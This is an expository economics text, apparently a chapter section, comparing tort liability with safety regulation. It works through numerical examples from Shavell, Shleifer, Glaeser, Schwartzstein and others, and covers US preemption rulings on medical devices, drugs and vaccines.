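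If a lawsuit over a restaurant fire cost $50,000 and every fire led to one, the negligence rule would cost $500 per restaurant, as much as inspecting all of them and five times as much as random inspection with a $10,000 fine. Liability may therefore be no cheaper than regulation for precautions that an inspector can see in a few minutes. It is more likely to be cheaper for conduct that would be expensive to monitor all year, such as where staff hang decorations.

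Medical claims are an imperfect guide to fire claims, because the cause of a patient's injury is often hard to establish. Lawsuits also compensate victims, which inspections don't. A fair comparison would need the cost of an inspection agency that prevented as much harm as lawsuits do.

Courts decide few liability claims themselves. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, says that 99.8% of clinical negligence cases did not go to trial in 2024–25. The two sides usually negotiate based on what a court would probably decide, so the mistakes they expect from courts can affect payments even in cases that no judge hears.

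### How much courts' mistakes matter

The negligence rule can still lead restaurants to install sprinklers even if courts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose courts wrongly blame 20% of the restaurants that had sprinklers and wrongly excuse 20% of those that didn't. A restaurant with sprinklers then expects to pay $2,200, including the cost of the system, while one without expects to pay $3,200. Restaurants would stop installing sprinklers only if courts made mistakes in more than 40% of both types of case.

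Wrongly excusing careless restaurants weakens the incentive four times as much as wrongly blaming careful ones, because careless restaurants have four times as many fires. The margin for error is smaller when a precaution is barely worth taking. If sprinklers cost $2,900, error rates above 22% would discourage restaurants from installing them.

Inspectors make mistakes too. If they misjudged 20% of the restaurants they visited, they would have to visit 3.3% of restaurants instead of 2% to make sprinklers worth installing.

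Shleifer (2010) is much more pessimistic about courts. In *Efficient Regulation*, he argues that rich countries regulate so much mainly because courts are expensive, unpredictable and biased. Shavell put more weight on what regulators know and on whether injurers would have to pay.

Shleifer's main example is safety at work. In principle, employers with dangerous factories have to offer higher wages, unions can negotiate safety terms, insurers can insist on precautions, and injured workers can sue. But contracts, insurance and lawsuits all depend on courts. An employer under pressure to cut costs may skimp on safety if it can drag out a case until an injured worker accepts a small settlement.

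Judges have weak incentives to investigate thoroughly, since they can keep their jobs and pay even if they don't. They are trained in law, not engineering, and rely on experts paid by the two sides. Some sympathise with workers and others with employers, and this can influence which witnesses they believe. Appeal courts seldom review findings of fact.

A safety standard replaces some of these judgements with simpler questions, such as whether a factory has enough fire exits or whether its workers are wearing helmets. An agency can employ specialists to set the standard and reward inspectors for finding violations. Even if a court makes the final decision, it can work from a checklist.

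The evidence that judges differ is fairly strong. Shleifer cites a study of 5,000 company bankruptcies by Tom Chang and Antoinette Schoar, who found that some judges systematically favoured creditors more than others did. Anthony Niblett found that California appeal courts made arbitrary distinctions between very similar arbitration clauses, for instance because of the size of the print. But these studies cover bankruptcy and contracts, and don't measure how often courts misjudge care after an accident or whether firms take less care as a result.

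Shleifer also predicts more regulation where similar disputes are common, because the fixed cost of writing a rule is then spread over more cases. Casey Mulligan and Shleifer found that more populous US states and countries regulated more. This fits the theory, although larger places may have other reasons to regulate.

### Why large penalties tempt firms to corrupt the enforcer

A firm can also try to influence the officials who decide its case by bribing them, intimidating them or exhausting them with delays. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, working paper 2001, published 2003) argues that firms have more reason to do this under liability, because liability relies on large penalties that firms rarely owe.

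The table applies their model to the sprinkler example. It shows the smallest penalty that would make a restaurant spend $2,000 on sprinklers if inspectors visit half of all restaurants.

| Rule | Sprinklers reduce the chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | From 50% to 0 | $4,000 |
| Negligence rule | From 4% to 0 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | From 4% to 1% | $66,667 |

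If it costs $20,000 to corrupt a judge or an inspector, a restaurant would rather do that than pay $50,000, so neither form of liability works. The restaurant would still pay a $4,000 fine, so the safety standard works. If corruption costs only $3,000, none of the rules works, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that having no rule would be better than having one that only generates bribes.

If corruption costs more than $66,667, strict liability is the best of the three. In the model, some firms gain no safety from the precaution, and strict liability lets them skip it while a standard makes them pay for it. If sprinklers were useless in more than a third of restaurants, requiring them everywhere would cost more than it saved.

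Corruption also limits how much an agency can save by inspecting rarely and imposing large fines. If a restaurant can bribe an inspector $20,000 to avoid any fine, a $100,000 fine deters it no more than a $20,000 fine. Inspectors would have to visit at least 10% of restaurants instead of 2%, which raises the cost of enforcement from $10 to $50 per restaurant.

The argument applies best to firms that try to influence a case once they face a penalty. In Glaeser and Shleifer's formal model, firms pay for influence before any accident happens. A restaurant deciding at that stage would compare the cost of influence with the $2,000 cost of sprinklers, so the size of the penalty would matter much less than their results suggest.

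Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. As companies grew, they had more to lose in court, but judges did not become correspondingly harder to corrupt. Glaeser and Shleifer cite Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor's estimates that the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and nothing in about 40% of cases.

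Low payments don't prove that companies corrupted the courts, because the law at the time also barred many claims if the worker or a colleague had been careless. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that judges adopted these rules under political pressure from manufacturers, but that explanation makes it hard to separate corruption from ordinary legal doctrine.

### How agencies fail

Companies can influence agencies too. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Shleifer accepts George Stigler's argument that regulators may be easier to capture than judges, because regulators deal with the same firms for years. In a study of 85 countries that Shleifer also cites, Simeon Djankov and colleagues found little evidence that rules on starting a business improved efficiency. The rules were more closely associated with corruption and poor government.

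Small fines offer less protection against regulatory capture than against bribery in a single case. A chain of 1,000 restaurants has little reason to bribe an inspector over a $4,000 fine, but it would save $2 million if the agency dropped the sprinkler rule. In their main comparison, Glaeser and Shleifer take the rule as given and examine whether firms will evade the penalty, which leaves out this incentive to lobby.

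Posner (2009), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, gives more credit to courts. Posner, then a federal appeals judge, notes that agency heads are political appointees whom congressional committees watch closely, while federal judges have secure jobs. An agency with a single mission may also become committed to a particular policy, whereas judges hear many kinds of cases and can bring an outsider's view.

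Posner also points out that a rule leaves out whatever its drafters didn't foresee. A fire code written before restaurants charged delivery bikes indoors might not cover the batteries, but a court could still consider whether a restaurant had charged them safely. However, courts can't act until someone sues, often long after a dangerous practice began, and the judge or jury deciding the case may have no technical training.

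Posner favours controls that apply before harm occurs when an accident could be catastrophic, since no threat of punishment deters everyone. Even if lawsuits prevented 99% of building collapses, the remaining 1% could do enough harm to justify a building code. Posner contrasts new drugs, which an agency can test before millions of people take them, with medical treatment, where doctors can't seek approval for every procedure.

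Neither Posner nor Shleifer weighs these strengths and weaknesses numerically, and they disagree partly because they judge the courts differently. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer in the journal *Public Choice*, makes the more basic objection that bias and broken commitments affect both courts and regulators. Showing that courts work badly is therefore not enough to justify regulation. Shleifer accepts much of this and acknowledges that regulators often lack expertise and incentives to work hard.

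### Separating inspectors from accident investigators

A government can make corruption harder by having different bodies check a firm before and after an accident. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) shows that this can help even if both bodies are corruptible.

In one model, a careless firm may bribe an inspector to keep quiet, and the government prevents this by rewarding inspectors for honest reports. Suppose a report would cost the firm an expected $40,000. A $40,000 bribe is worth only $32,000 to the inspector, because hiding the money is costly. If the same agency also investigates accidents, the firm can pay the bribe whatever happens, so the government must offer a reward of $32,000.

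Now suppose that a separate body investigates accidents and has a 20% chance of exposing both the carelessness and the bribe. The firm can usefully promise a bribe only for the other 80% of cases. It could offer $50,000 in those cases at the same average cost of $40,000. But larger bribes are harder to hide, so the $50,000 might be worth only $37,500 to the inspector, or $30,000 on average across all cases. A reward of $30,000 is then enough to keep the inspector honest.

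The benefit depends on large bribes losing a greater share of their value than small ones. If every bribe lost a fifth of its value, the government would have to offer $32,000 under either arrangement. In the basic model, each official expects the other to be honest. Without that assumption, the government must also pay the accident investigator to refuse bribes, and separation saves money only if the earlier inspections are frequent and accurate enough.

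Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes, which could involve its own failures, until the government moved investigations to a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it combined two offices that had separately overseen safety policy and investigations. Hiriart and colleagues use these cases as illustrations and don't measure whether either change affected corruption or accidents. They expect that separating regulation from investigation would require larger regulatory budgets.

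### Questions to add to Shavell's four

Answering Shavell's question about administrative costs requires knowing what a check costs and how many checks liability and regulation each need. Agency budgets and records of claims can provide reasonable estimates of both. The possibility of mistakes and corruption raises three more questions.

5. How often would courts and inspectors misjudge care, and in which direction? Researchers can measure inconsistency by giving the same file to several judges or inspectors. Measuring error is harder because someone has to know the right answer. It is most practical for plain facts, such as whether a restaurant had sprinklers.

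6. Who would gain from influencing the decision, and how much would it cost them? An analyst can estimate the gain from the size of the penalty and the cost of complying. The cost of influence is much harder to estimate because people hide bribes. Comparing similar agencies before and after a reform like Canada's could help, but governments often reform agencies after a scandal, when other things are changing too.

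7. How quickly would the agency or the courts respond to a new danger? Researchers can often answer this from public records, by comparing the date of the first known injuries with the dates of the first court judgment and the first rule.

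## Using liability and a standard together, and how strict to make the standard

A government can require injurers to meet a safety standard and also hold them liable for any harm that follows. Each injurer then takes as much care as the standard requires, or more if liability alone would induce more. Shavell shows that adding liability usually changes how strict the standard should be.

### Why the standard can be lower

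Lowering a safety standard reduces everyone's care if the regulator relies on the standard alone, but if injurers are also liable, it affects only those who were doing the minimum. The more dangerous injurers have more to lose in court, so they may already be taking more care than the standard requires. The standard therefore has to suit only the safer injurers, whom liability doesn't induce to do more than the minimum.

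Proposition 4 puts this into a condition. Let h(s) be the level of harm at which liability alone would lead an injurer to take exactly the care that the standard, s, requires. If the best standard leaves some injurers doing more than it demands, it satisfies

1 = −p′(s)·E[h | h < h(s)]

The last term is the average harm among injurers below h(s). A dollar added to the standard should prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm among the injurers it affects. Without liability, the condition is the same except that the average covers all injurers.

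When combined with liability, the optimal standard is lower than it would be without liability, but higher than the first-best level of care for the least dangerous injurer. Raising the standard slightly above that level costs the least dangerous injurer almost nothing, and it leads slightly more dangerous injurers, who were taking too little care, to take more.

If liability is very weak, injurers would take no more care than the standard requires, even if the regulator lowered it. Lowering it would therefore reduce everyone's care, so the best standard is the one the regulator would choose without liability. If injurers are certain to be sued and can pay in full, they take first-best care without a standard, so the best standard is zero.

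It follows that regulation alone is enough when liability is too weak to make anyone take more care than the standard requires, and that liability alone is enough when injurers expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Between these extremes, it is best to use both (Proposition 5).

Shavell also concludes that a standard used with liability should certainly be lower than one used alone if the injurer with the most to lose in court would take more care than the standard used alone would require. Under strict liability, this happens when the probability of suit, multiplied by the smaller of an injurer's assets and the worst possible harm, is greater than average harm.

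### What the second tool saves

In Shavell's numerical example, injurers could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the standard is $86.12 when regulation is used alone. The table gives his best standards for use with liability, along with average costs per injurer recalculated from his formulas.

| Assets and chance of suit | Best standard with liability | Levels of harm at which it binds | Cost: liability alone | Cost: standard alone | Cost: both |
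|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dilution: $80,000, 90% | $70 | 3 of 91 | 94.73 | 96.13 | 94.73 |
| Moderate dilution: $70,000, 65% | $76 | 21 of 91 | 96.17 | 96.13 | 96.04 |
| Severe dilution: $60,000, 50% | $86.12 | 91 of 91 | 99.44 | 96.13 | 96.13 |

The condition explains both standards, since each is close to first-best care for the average potential harm among the injurers it binds. With mild dilution, a $70 standard binds only injurers who could do $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000 of harm. Their potential harm averages $11,000, for which first-best care is $70.03. With moderate dilution, a $76 standard binds injurers who could do up to $30,000 of harm. Their average is $20,000, for which first-best care is $76.01.

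The savings from using both are small. With mild dilution, adding the standard to liability saves a tenth of a cent per injurer, too little to pay for any inspection. With moderate dilution, using both saves 8 cents per injurer compared with the standard alone and 13 cents compared with liability alone. Administrative costs may eliminate even the 8-cent saving. If the liability system costs $200 per accident, as Shavell supposes for illustration, lawsuits would cost about 7 cents per injurer.

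Setting the wrong standard matters much more. If a regulator kept the $86.12 standard with mild dilution, the two tools together would cost $95.79, which is $1.07 more than liability with no standard. Using the $70 standard with severe dilution would cost $3.04 more than using the right one. Adding liability to an existing standard, or a standard to existing liability, therefore does not always help.

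The moderate case also shows a limit of Shavell's simple test. After an accident, an injurer expects to pay at most 65% of $70,000, or $45,500, which is less than the average harm of $55,000. The test's condition is therefore not met, and nobody would voluntarily exceed $86.12, yet the best standard is about $10 below that amount.

### When injurers misjudge the danger

A standard does more good when injurers underestimate the risk. In Shavell's extended example, dilution is mild. Only the regulator knows the common part of the harm, which injurers expect to be $10,000 on average.

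If the common part really is $10,000, the best standard to use beside liability is again $70. If it is $20,000, the best standard rises to $81, and using both tools costs $97.26 per injurer, compared with $97.66 for liability alone and $97.80 for the standard alone. If the common part is zero, the best standard is also zero, because nearly all injurers already take too much care.

The $81 standard saves 40 cents, the largest gain from using liability and a standard together in Shavell's examples. But telling injurers the true danger would again save more, because liability alone would then cost only $97.02.

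### Uncertainty about what courts will require

In Shavell's model, liability fails because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen consider injurers who always face suit and can always pay, but don't know how much care a court will expect under the negligence rule (*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper for an article published in 1990).

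Suppose an injurer could do $55,000 of harm, so that first-best care is again $86.12 and leaves $10 of expected harm. The court is equally likely to require any amount within $5 of the right level, so an injurer who takes first-best care has a 50% chance of being found negligent. Another dollar of care would prevent a dollar of expected harm, which saves the injurer 50 cents on average. It would also cut the chance of having to pay for the $10 of expected harm by 10 percentage points, which saves another dollar. The injurer gains $1.50 by spending $1, and ends up spending about $88.50, which is too much.

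If the court might require any amount within $20 of the right level, an extra dollar of care lowers the chance of a negligence finding by only 2.5 points. That dollar is worth 75 cents to the injurer in all, so the injurer reduces spending on care to about $84. In this example, the injurer happens to choose the right level of care only when the range is $10 either way.

Kolstad and colleagues prove that, in general, a little uncertainty makes injurers take too much care and a lot makes them take too little. Kolstad and colleagues expect uncertainty to be high for new technologies such as genetic engineering and low for car accidents. Injurers are also more likely to take too little care when extra precautions are expensive or when they expect courts to be lenient.

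A standard helps only when injurers would otherwise take too little care. With the $20 range, the best standard is $76.12, which leads the injurer to spend the full $86.12. If the regulator required $86.12, the injurer would spend about $89 to guard against a court that required more. With the $5 range, injurers already take too much care, and a standard that affected them would increase the excess.

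These results depend on Kolstad and colleagues' strong assumption that injurers who face a $76.12 standard conclude that no court will accept less, and so raise their estimate of what courts will demand. An injurer whose expectations didn't change would already be planning to spend $84 and would ignore the standard.

The proof also had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out in a comment with the same title. It uses average harm to calculate what an injurer expects to pay, although injurers pay only when a court finds them negligent. Courts may demand more care where the harm is worse, so harm could be above average in the cases where they find negligence. The proof works if courts base damages on the harm that was expected beforehand and the chance of an accident doesn't depend on how the court sees the case. The example above avoids the problem because the harm is always $55,000.

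Schmitz's more basic objection is that the regulator in this model knows the first-best level of care and could require it, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would use liability.

### Injurers who differ in wealth or in their chance of being sued

Schmitz's objection that damages should account for harms that never lead to a lawsuit also applies to using liability and a standard together. If courts raise damages to h/q (the harm divided by the probability of a lawsuit) and all injurers have the same wealth, combining the two has no advantage.

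Injurers who can afford the larger award already take first-best care, so a standard could only make them take too much. Those who can't afford it take less care, all at the same level. A standard high enough to raise that level would also bind everyone else, so liability would have no effect.

Using both liability and a standard becomes worthwhile again if injurers differ in wealth. Suppose every injurer in Shavell's example is certain to be sued, and half own only $20,000 while the rest can pay for any harm. Liability alone costs $99.03 per injurer because the poor take too little care, while the standard alone costs $96.13. Adding liability to the $86.12 standard reduces the cost to $95.92, since the rich now take more care where they could do more harm. Lowering the standard to $84.59 reduces the cost further, to $95.84.

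Schmitz proves that in such cases the best standard to combine with liability is always lower than the best standard used alone. It is a compromise between the poor, who need the full $86.12, and the rich, who need no standard. Differences in wealth are easy to observe in most industries, so they are a stronger reason to use liability and a standard together than a permanent error by the courts.

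Differences in the chance of suit have a similar effect. Rouillon proves that joint use is then always optimal, and that both the standard and the damages should be less severe than if either tool were used alone. In the earlier example, where half of injurers are certain to face suit and half have a one-in-five chance, adding a standard lowers the best award from three times the harm to the harm itself. The best standard is again $84.59. Because the standard constrains the injurers who usually escape suit, courts no longer have to charge the others more than the harm they cause.

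### How a low standard can make the negligence rule work

In the severe case in the table, liability adds nothing to the standard. That result depends on strict liability. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) explains that under the negligence rule, a standard can prevent serious carelessness and leave lesser carelessness to the courts.

Suppose an injurer who could do $100,000 of harm has $60,000 and an even chance of being sued. First-best care costs $92.10, and an injurer who takes it owes nothing. The cheapest careless choice is to spend $80.06 on care and expect to pay $10 in damages, which saves $2.04. Being only slightly careless costs more than first-best care, since an injurer who spends $90 expects to pay another $3.70 in damages, for a total of $93.70.

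The regulator therefore needs only to rule out the spending levels that the injurer would prefer to the court's requirement. Any standard between about $87.21 and $92.10 leads this injurer to spend $92.10, the ideal level, because the court requires it. So the regulator doesn't have to know the ideal level exactly.

Adding liability also lowers the expected fine needed to enforce the standard. Without liability, someone who ignored a $92.10 standard would spend nothing on care, so the expected fine would have to be at least $92.10. With liability, careless injurers save only $2.04 by ignoring the standard, so an expected fine slightly above that is enough.

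A single standard can't work perfectly for injurers who pose different risks, but it can still help. In the severe case, the negligence rule alone costs $96.55 per injurer and the uniform standard alone costs $96.13. Combining the negligence rule with an $85 standard lowers the cost to $95.81, and injurers who could do up to $90,000 of harm then take at least first-best care. Under strict liability, adding a standard for the same injurers would bring no gain, so a regulator needs to know which rule the courts apply.

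De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that under strict liability, the method works only if care also reduces the size of the harm, and only when the problem is injurers' lack of assets rather than a lack of lawsuits. It also fails if small violations are the profitable ones. A firm might leak so little of a chemical that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue, and a standard aimed at gross carelessness wouldn't stop it.

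Courts also can't fully compensate some victims, such as people who die. D’Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, study this case when potential victims can change their exposure to the danger. They find that the negligence rule alone is then inefficient, and that adding a standard may allow courts to demand more care. The standard should be lower than the level of care courts demand. This fits the reasoning above, since low damages make gross carelessness more tempting and a standard can rule it out.

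### Precautions a regulator can't see

So far we have treated care as a single amount that an inspector could check. In practice, inspectors can see only some of a firm's precautions, while liability can influence all of them.

Bhole and Wagner (2008), in *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, show that this is a reason to use both tools even when firms can pay for all the harm they do. In their model, a firm may escape paying damages. Raising damages to offset this doesn't remove the case for using both tools, provided society counts the firm's expected liability payments as a cost.

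Their model allows only two levels of visible care, and the higher one is always best, so it can't show whether a standard is too strict. *Standards and Incentives in Safety Regulation* (Reinshagen, 2010) lets visible care vary continuously. Limited liability makes firms neglect precautions that nobody can see. How the regulator should respond depends on whether the visible precautions replace the hidden ones or rely on them.

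Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 of harm, and keeping staff alert costs 20. One plant could install an alarm that staff have to answer, and another could install an automatic valve that works without them. Either device costs 30. The table shows the chance of an accident and, in brackets, the total cost of precautions and expected harm.

| Precautions | Plant with alarm option | Plant with valve option |
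|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (100) | 10% (100) |
| Device only | 8% (110) | 4% (70) |
| Alert staff only | 9% (110) | 4% (60) |
| Both | 4% (90) | 3% (80) |

Ideally, the first plant would have the alarm and alert staff, and the second would have alert staff and no valve. But suppose each firm has only 300 in assets. Keeping staff alert would then cost either firm 20 but reduce its expected damages by at most 18, so neither would do it. At the first plant, nobody would respond to the alarm, so requiring it would raise the total cost from 100 to 110, and the regulator shouldn't do so. At the second, requiring the valve would reduce the total cost from 100 to 70, even though the valve would be wasteful if the staff were alert.

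Reinshagen proves the general version. If firms' liability is limited enough, the standard should be above its ideal level for precautions that replace hidden care and below it for precautions that depend on hidden care. If the precaution and hidden care don't affect each other, the standard should stay at the ideal level.

With milder limits on liability, requiring a device can encourage hidden care. If the first firm owned 600, alert staff would save it 24 in expected damages once it had the alarm, so it would pay for them. The regulator should then require the alarm, and the total cost would fall to 90. A safety expert who judged the alarm on its own would miss both this effect and the waste when the firm owned only 300.

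### A procedure for setting the standard

A regulator working alongside the courts can set a standard in five steps.

1. Estimate what different injurers would expect to pay after an accident, and find out whether courts apply strict liability or the negligence rule.

2. Set a provisional standard as if there were no liability, using average harm.

3. Remove the injurers who would exceed that standard because of liability, reset it for the average harm of those who remain, and repeat. With mild dilution in Shavell's example, this reduces the standard from $86.12 to $81.75, then $78.04, and eventually $70.03. The moderate case would stay at $86.12, because nobody exceeds it. The regulator should therefore also try some much lower standards and compare total costs. Under the negligence rule, it should check whether a standard would make serious carelessness unprofitable.

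4. Adjust for precautions that inspectors can't see. Require more of those that work without hidden care, and be wary of those that depend on it.

5. Compare the saving with the cost of inspections and lawsuits, and drop the second tool if it doesn't pay for itself.

The regulator should judge a standard by the injurers who would do exactly what it requires. The standard is too strict if the last dollar they spend on care prevents less than a dollar of harm, and too lax if it prevents more. With mild dilution, the last dollar spent to meet a standard of $86.12 would prevent only 65 cents of harm, so that standard is too strict. With severe dilution, the last dollar spent to meet a $70 standard would prevent $1.41 of harm, so that standard is too lax.

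Regulators will rarely have such exact figures, but they can look for rougher signs. A standard may be too strict if many firms that could pay for their accidents, and would be sued for them, do only what it requires, especially at sites where an accident could do little harm. It may be too lax if serious accidents keep happening at firms that met the standard but couldn't pay their victims.

Even if many firms do only the minimum, the standard isn't necessarily too lax. Under strict liability with severe dilution, every injurer does exactly what the best standard requires. An accident at a compliant firm doesn't prove that the standard is too lax either, since even first-best care leaves some risk.

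## Deciding whether meeting the standard should protect a firm from suit

When a firm meets the safety standard but still causes an accident, lawmakers must decide whether it owes damages. They can leave its liability unchanged, reduce the damages, or protect the firm completely. Lawyers call full protection a compliance defence.

### Why Shavell opposed full protection

Shavell gave two reasons in 1984 for letting victims sue firms that had complied. One is that a standard is only a minimum. A firm that owes nothing once it meets the standard has no reason to do more, even if its plant stands next to a school.

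In Shavell's numerical example with mild dilution, the best standard to use alongside liability was $70, and care and expected harm together averaged $94.73. If meeting that standard protected injurers from suit, they would all spend exactly $70 on care, and the average would rise to $120.15. Raising the standard to $86.12, the best level for regulation alone, would reduce the average to $96.13. Lawmakers who introduce a compliance defence should therefore check whether regulators set the existing standards low because they expected liability to induce further care. With severe dilution, the defence would add no cost, because under strict liability nobody does more than the best standard requires.

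Shavell's other reason is that courts can examine details that would be too expensive for regulators to check, such as where a restaurant's staff hang decorations. If meeting the fire code protected the restaurant from every claim over a fire, it would have no legal reason to be careful about such details. This is an argument for limiting any protection to the precautions the regulator examined.

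A compliance defence also removes the incentive strict liability gives firms to limit how much of a dangerous activity they do. The best-known economic argument for protection is based on the opposite concern, that firms do too little of it.

### Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reply

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the fear of mistaken judgments can keep useful firms from operating. A drug company may earn much less from a new drug than the drug is worth to society. If the company also expects to pay damages even when it has done nothing wrong, it may not sell the drug.

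In their model, each firm decides whether to operate and whether to take a precaution. The precaution is worthwhile for risky firms but does nothing for safe ones. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took the precaution but sometimes misjudges whether it should have. Before any accident, a regulator classifies firms as safe or risky, and sometimes misclassifies them. The government can't subsidise firms.

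If firms received the full social value of what they do, strict liability alone would be enough.

An example shows what changes when firms receive less. Suppose several companies are each considering a new drug that might do $800 million of harm. Monitoring patients costs $30 million. It cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 4% for a risky drug but leaves it at 5% for a safe one. For each kind of drug, half the companies would earn $4 million and half $50 million. Courts apply the negligence rule and misjudge a quarter of the drugs of each kind.

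If courts award the full $800 million, a company that sells a risky drug without monitoring expects to pay $60 million, so it will either monitor or stay out of the market. But a company that sells a safe drug without monitoring expects to pay $10 million, so those that would earn only $4 million will stay out of the market too. A smaller award doesn't solve the problem, because companies with risky drugs won't monitor unless the award is at least $400 million, and even that would cost companies with safe drugs an expected $5 million, which is still more than the $4 million some of them would earn.

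Now suppose a regulator has decided that 100 of the drugs don't need monitoring, and is right about 90 of them. The table shows the total value of these 100 drugs to society, in millions of dollars, after subtracting expected harm and any monitoring costs.

| Damages if a drug classed as safe does harm | Each drug is worth $90 million before harm | Each drug is worth $70 million before harm |
|---|---|---|
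| Full ($800 million) | 2,390 | 1,390 |
| Reduced ($200 million) | 4,550 | 2,650 |
| None | 4,600 | 2,600 |

With reduced damages, a company with a safe drug expects to pay only $2.5 million, so all 90 safe drugs reach patients. A company with a misclassified risky drug expects to pay $15 million, which is too little to make it monitor but enough to keep out the five companies that would earn $4 million.

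Whether to keep those five out depends on what their drugs are worth. An unmonitored risky drug causes $80 million in expected harm. If the drug is worth $90 million, patients are better off having it, so full protection is best. If it is worth $70 million, they are better off without it, so reduced damages are best.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer prove the general version. When the regulator's classification is worth using at all, full protection from suit is best if the activity is worth having even when firms negligently skip the precaution. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages, not eliminate them. If the regulator never mistook a risky firm for a safe one, there would be no reason to hold the firms it cleared liable.

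They conclude that full protection "should be quite rare". It might suit vaccines or treatments for the terminally ill, but not aircraft maintenance, since a badly maintained aircraft probably does more expected harm than good.

The model has only one precaution, and the court always sees whether the firm took it. It therefore doesn't address Shavell's point about behaviour that the regulator never examined. It also assumes that firms can pay any award, so it gives little reason to protect firms with few assets from suit.

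The ban on subsidies also matters, because a government that already buys or funds a product could pay more for it and leave liability in place. Schwartzstein and Shleifer reply that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy about 25 cents. They use the same figure to argue that a firm creates an unrewarded social gain of $5,000 whenever it replaces $20,000 of unemployment benefits with wages. But almost any employer could claim that gain when jobs are scarce, so it is a weak reason to protect a dangerous industry in particular.

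### How US law treats devices and drugs

American courts have faced this choice over medical products. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and many medical devices before companies can sell them, while injured patients usually sue under state law. Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, so a manufacturer that can rely on preemption has, in effect, a compliance defence.

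In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave this protection to devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court relied on a 1976 Act that barred states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones. Galasso and Luo (2024) explain in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that the protection covers what the FDA has reviewed, typically the design. Plaintiffs have since tried to get around it by alleging manufacturing defects.

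Most devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows only that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The ruling doesn't protect these devices. Between 1995 and 2020, the FDA received 888 new applications for premarket approval and 86,856 by the easier route, so the protection applies to only about 1% of new applications. This fits Shavell's second argument fairly well, since patients lose the right to sue only over devices the regulator has examined closely.

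A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over an inadequate warning. Congress had passed no equivalent clause for prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court protected makers of generic drugs from such claims because they must copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version. All three rulings are based on federal statutes and rules, so Congress can change which firms are protected.

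Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test would draw the line differently. A life-saving drug would have a better claim to protection than a cosmetic implant, even if the implant had passed premarket approval. But the Court's distinction has some economic logic. A drug company may learn of a side effect years after approval, and liability gives it a reason to update the warning promptly.

### When approval already makes firms careful enough

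In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) see less reason to treat drugs and devices differently. They argue that liability doesn't improve safety if the FDA already requires more safety than liability would induce.

Suppose the threat of lawsuits alone would lead a company to test a drug on 1,000 patients, but the FDA requires 3,000. The company tests it on 3,000 whether or not patients can sue, so liability affects only the price. If the drug costs $100 to supply and lawsuits add $20, a patient who values it at $110 after allowing for its risks won't buy it. Protecting the company from suit would lower the price without making the drug more dangerous.

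If liability would have led the company to test 5,000 patients, protection would lower the drug's price but also reduce testing, and patients might be worse off. The argument also depends on the FDA informing patients about the risk, because when patients underestimate a danger, a higher price usefully discourages them from taking the drug.

Philipson and colleagues think that the FDA usually requires more precaution than liability would induce, partly because firms seldom run more trials than the agency demands. But the number of trials doesn't show whether firms would be as careful in manufacturing, or in following up patients after launch, if nobody could sue. Philipson and colleagues accept that protection from suit could reduce safety where liability makes up for poor enforcement by the FDA.

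### Protecting vaccine makers and compensating patients

Congress combined protection from suit with compensation for vaccine injuries. Lawsuits between 1980 and 1986 had claimed $3.6 billion in damages, and Congress feared that manufacturers would leave the market. Under a 1986 Act, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must file a claim with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988, before suing. If the injury is on the program's list and appeared within the listed time, claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

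People who accept the program's decision can't sue the manufacturer, while those who reject it can sue, but not for failure to warn. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act also rules out claims over a vaccine's design.

A tax on each dose pays for the program. At first, the tax matched each vaccine's expected liability costs. It was $4.56 for DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but 6 cents for DT, which omits the whooping cough component that had prompted many lawsuits. Prices therefore still reflected the danger, as they would under the corrective tax that Shavell compared with liability. In 1998 a flat tax of 75 cents for each disease covered replaced these rates, so the tax no longer rose with a vaccine's danger.

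Philipson and colleagues used the two vaccines to estimate how liability affected prices. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. After lawsuits over DTP multiplied, its price rose, and in 1986 liability accounted for nearly 96% of it. Between 1988 and 1995, DTP's pre-tax price fell by 34% after inflation, while DT's rose slightly. This is good evidence that liability had made DTP expensive, because DTP's extra component cost almost nothing to produce.

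They estimate that the lower price raised the combined benefit to buyers and producers by 11%. That figure is less certain because it assumes demand for vaccines responds to price as much as demand for other drugs does. Since every state requires children to get these vaccines for school, a lower price may have changed few families' decisions.

The evidence on safety is weaker still. Vaccines introduced before the program averaged 15.4 reported adverse events per 100,000 doses, compared with 9.3 for those introduced afterwards, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The vaccines protect against different diseases, and nobody checked whether they had caused the reported events. The reporting system also began only in 1990, so it can't be used to measure how safe vaccines were when manufacturers faced ordinary lawsuits.

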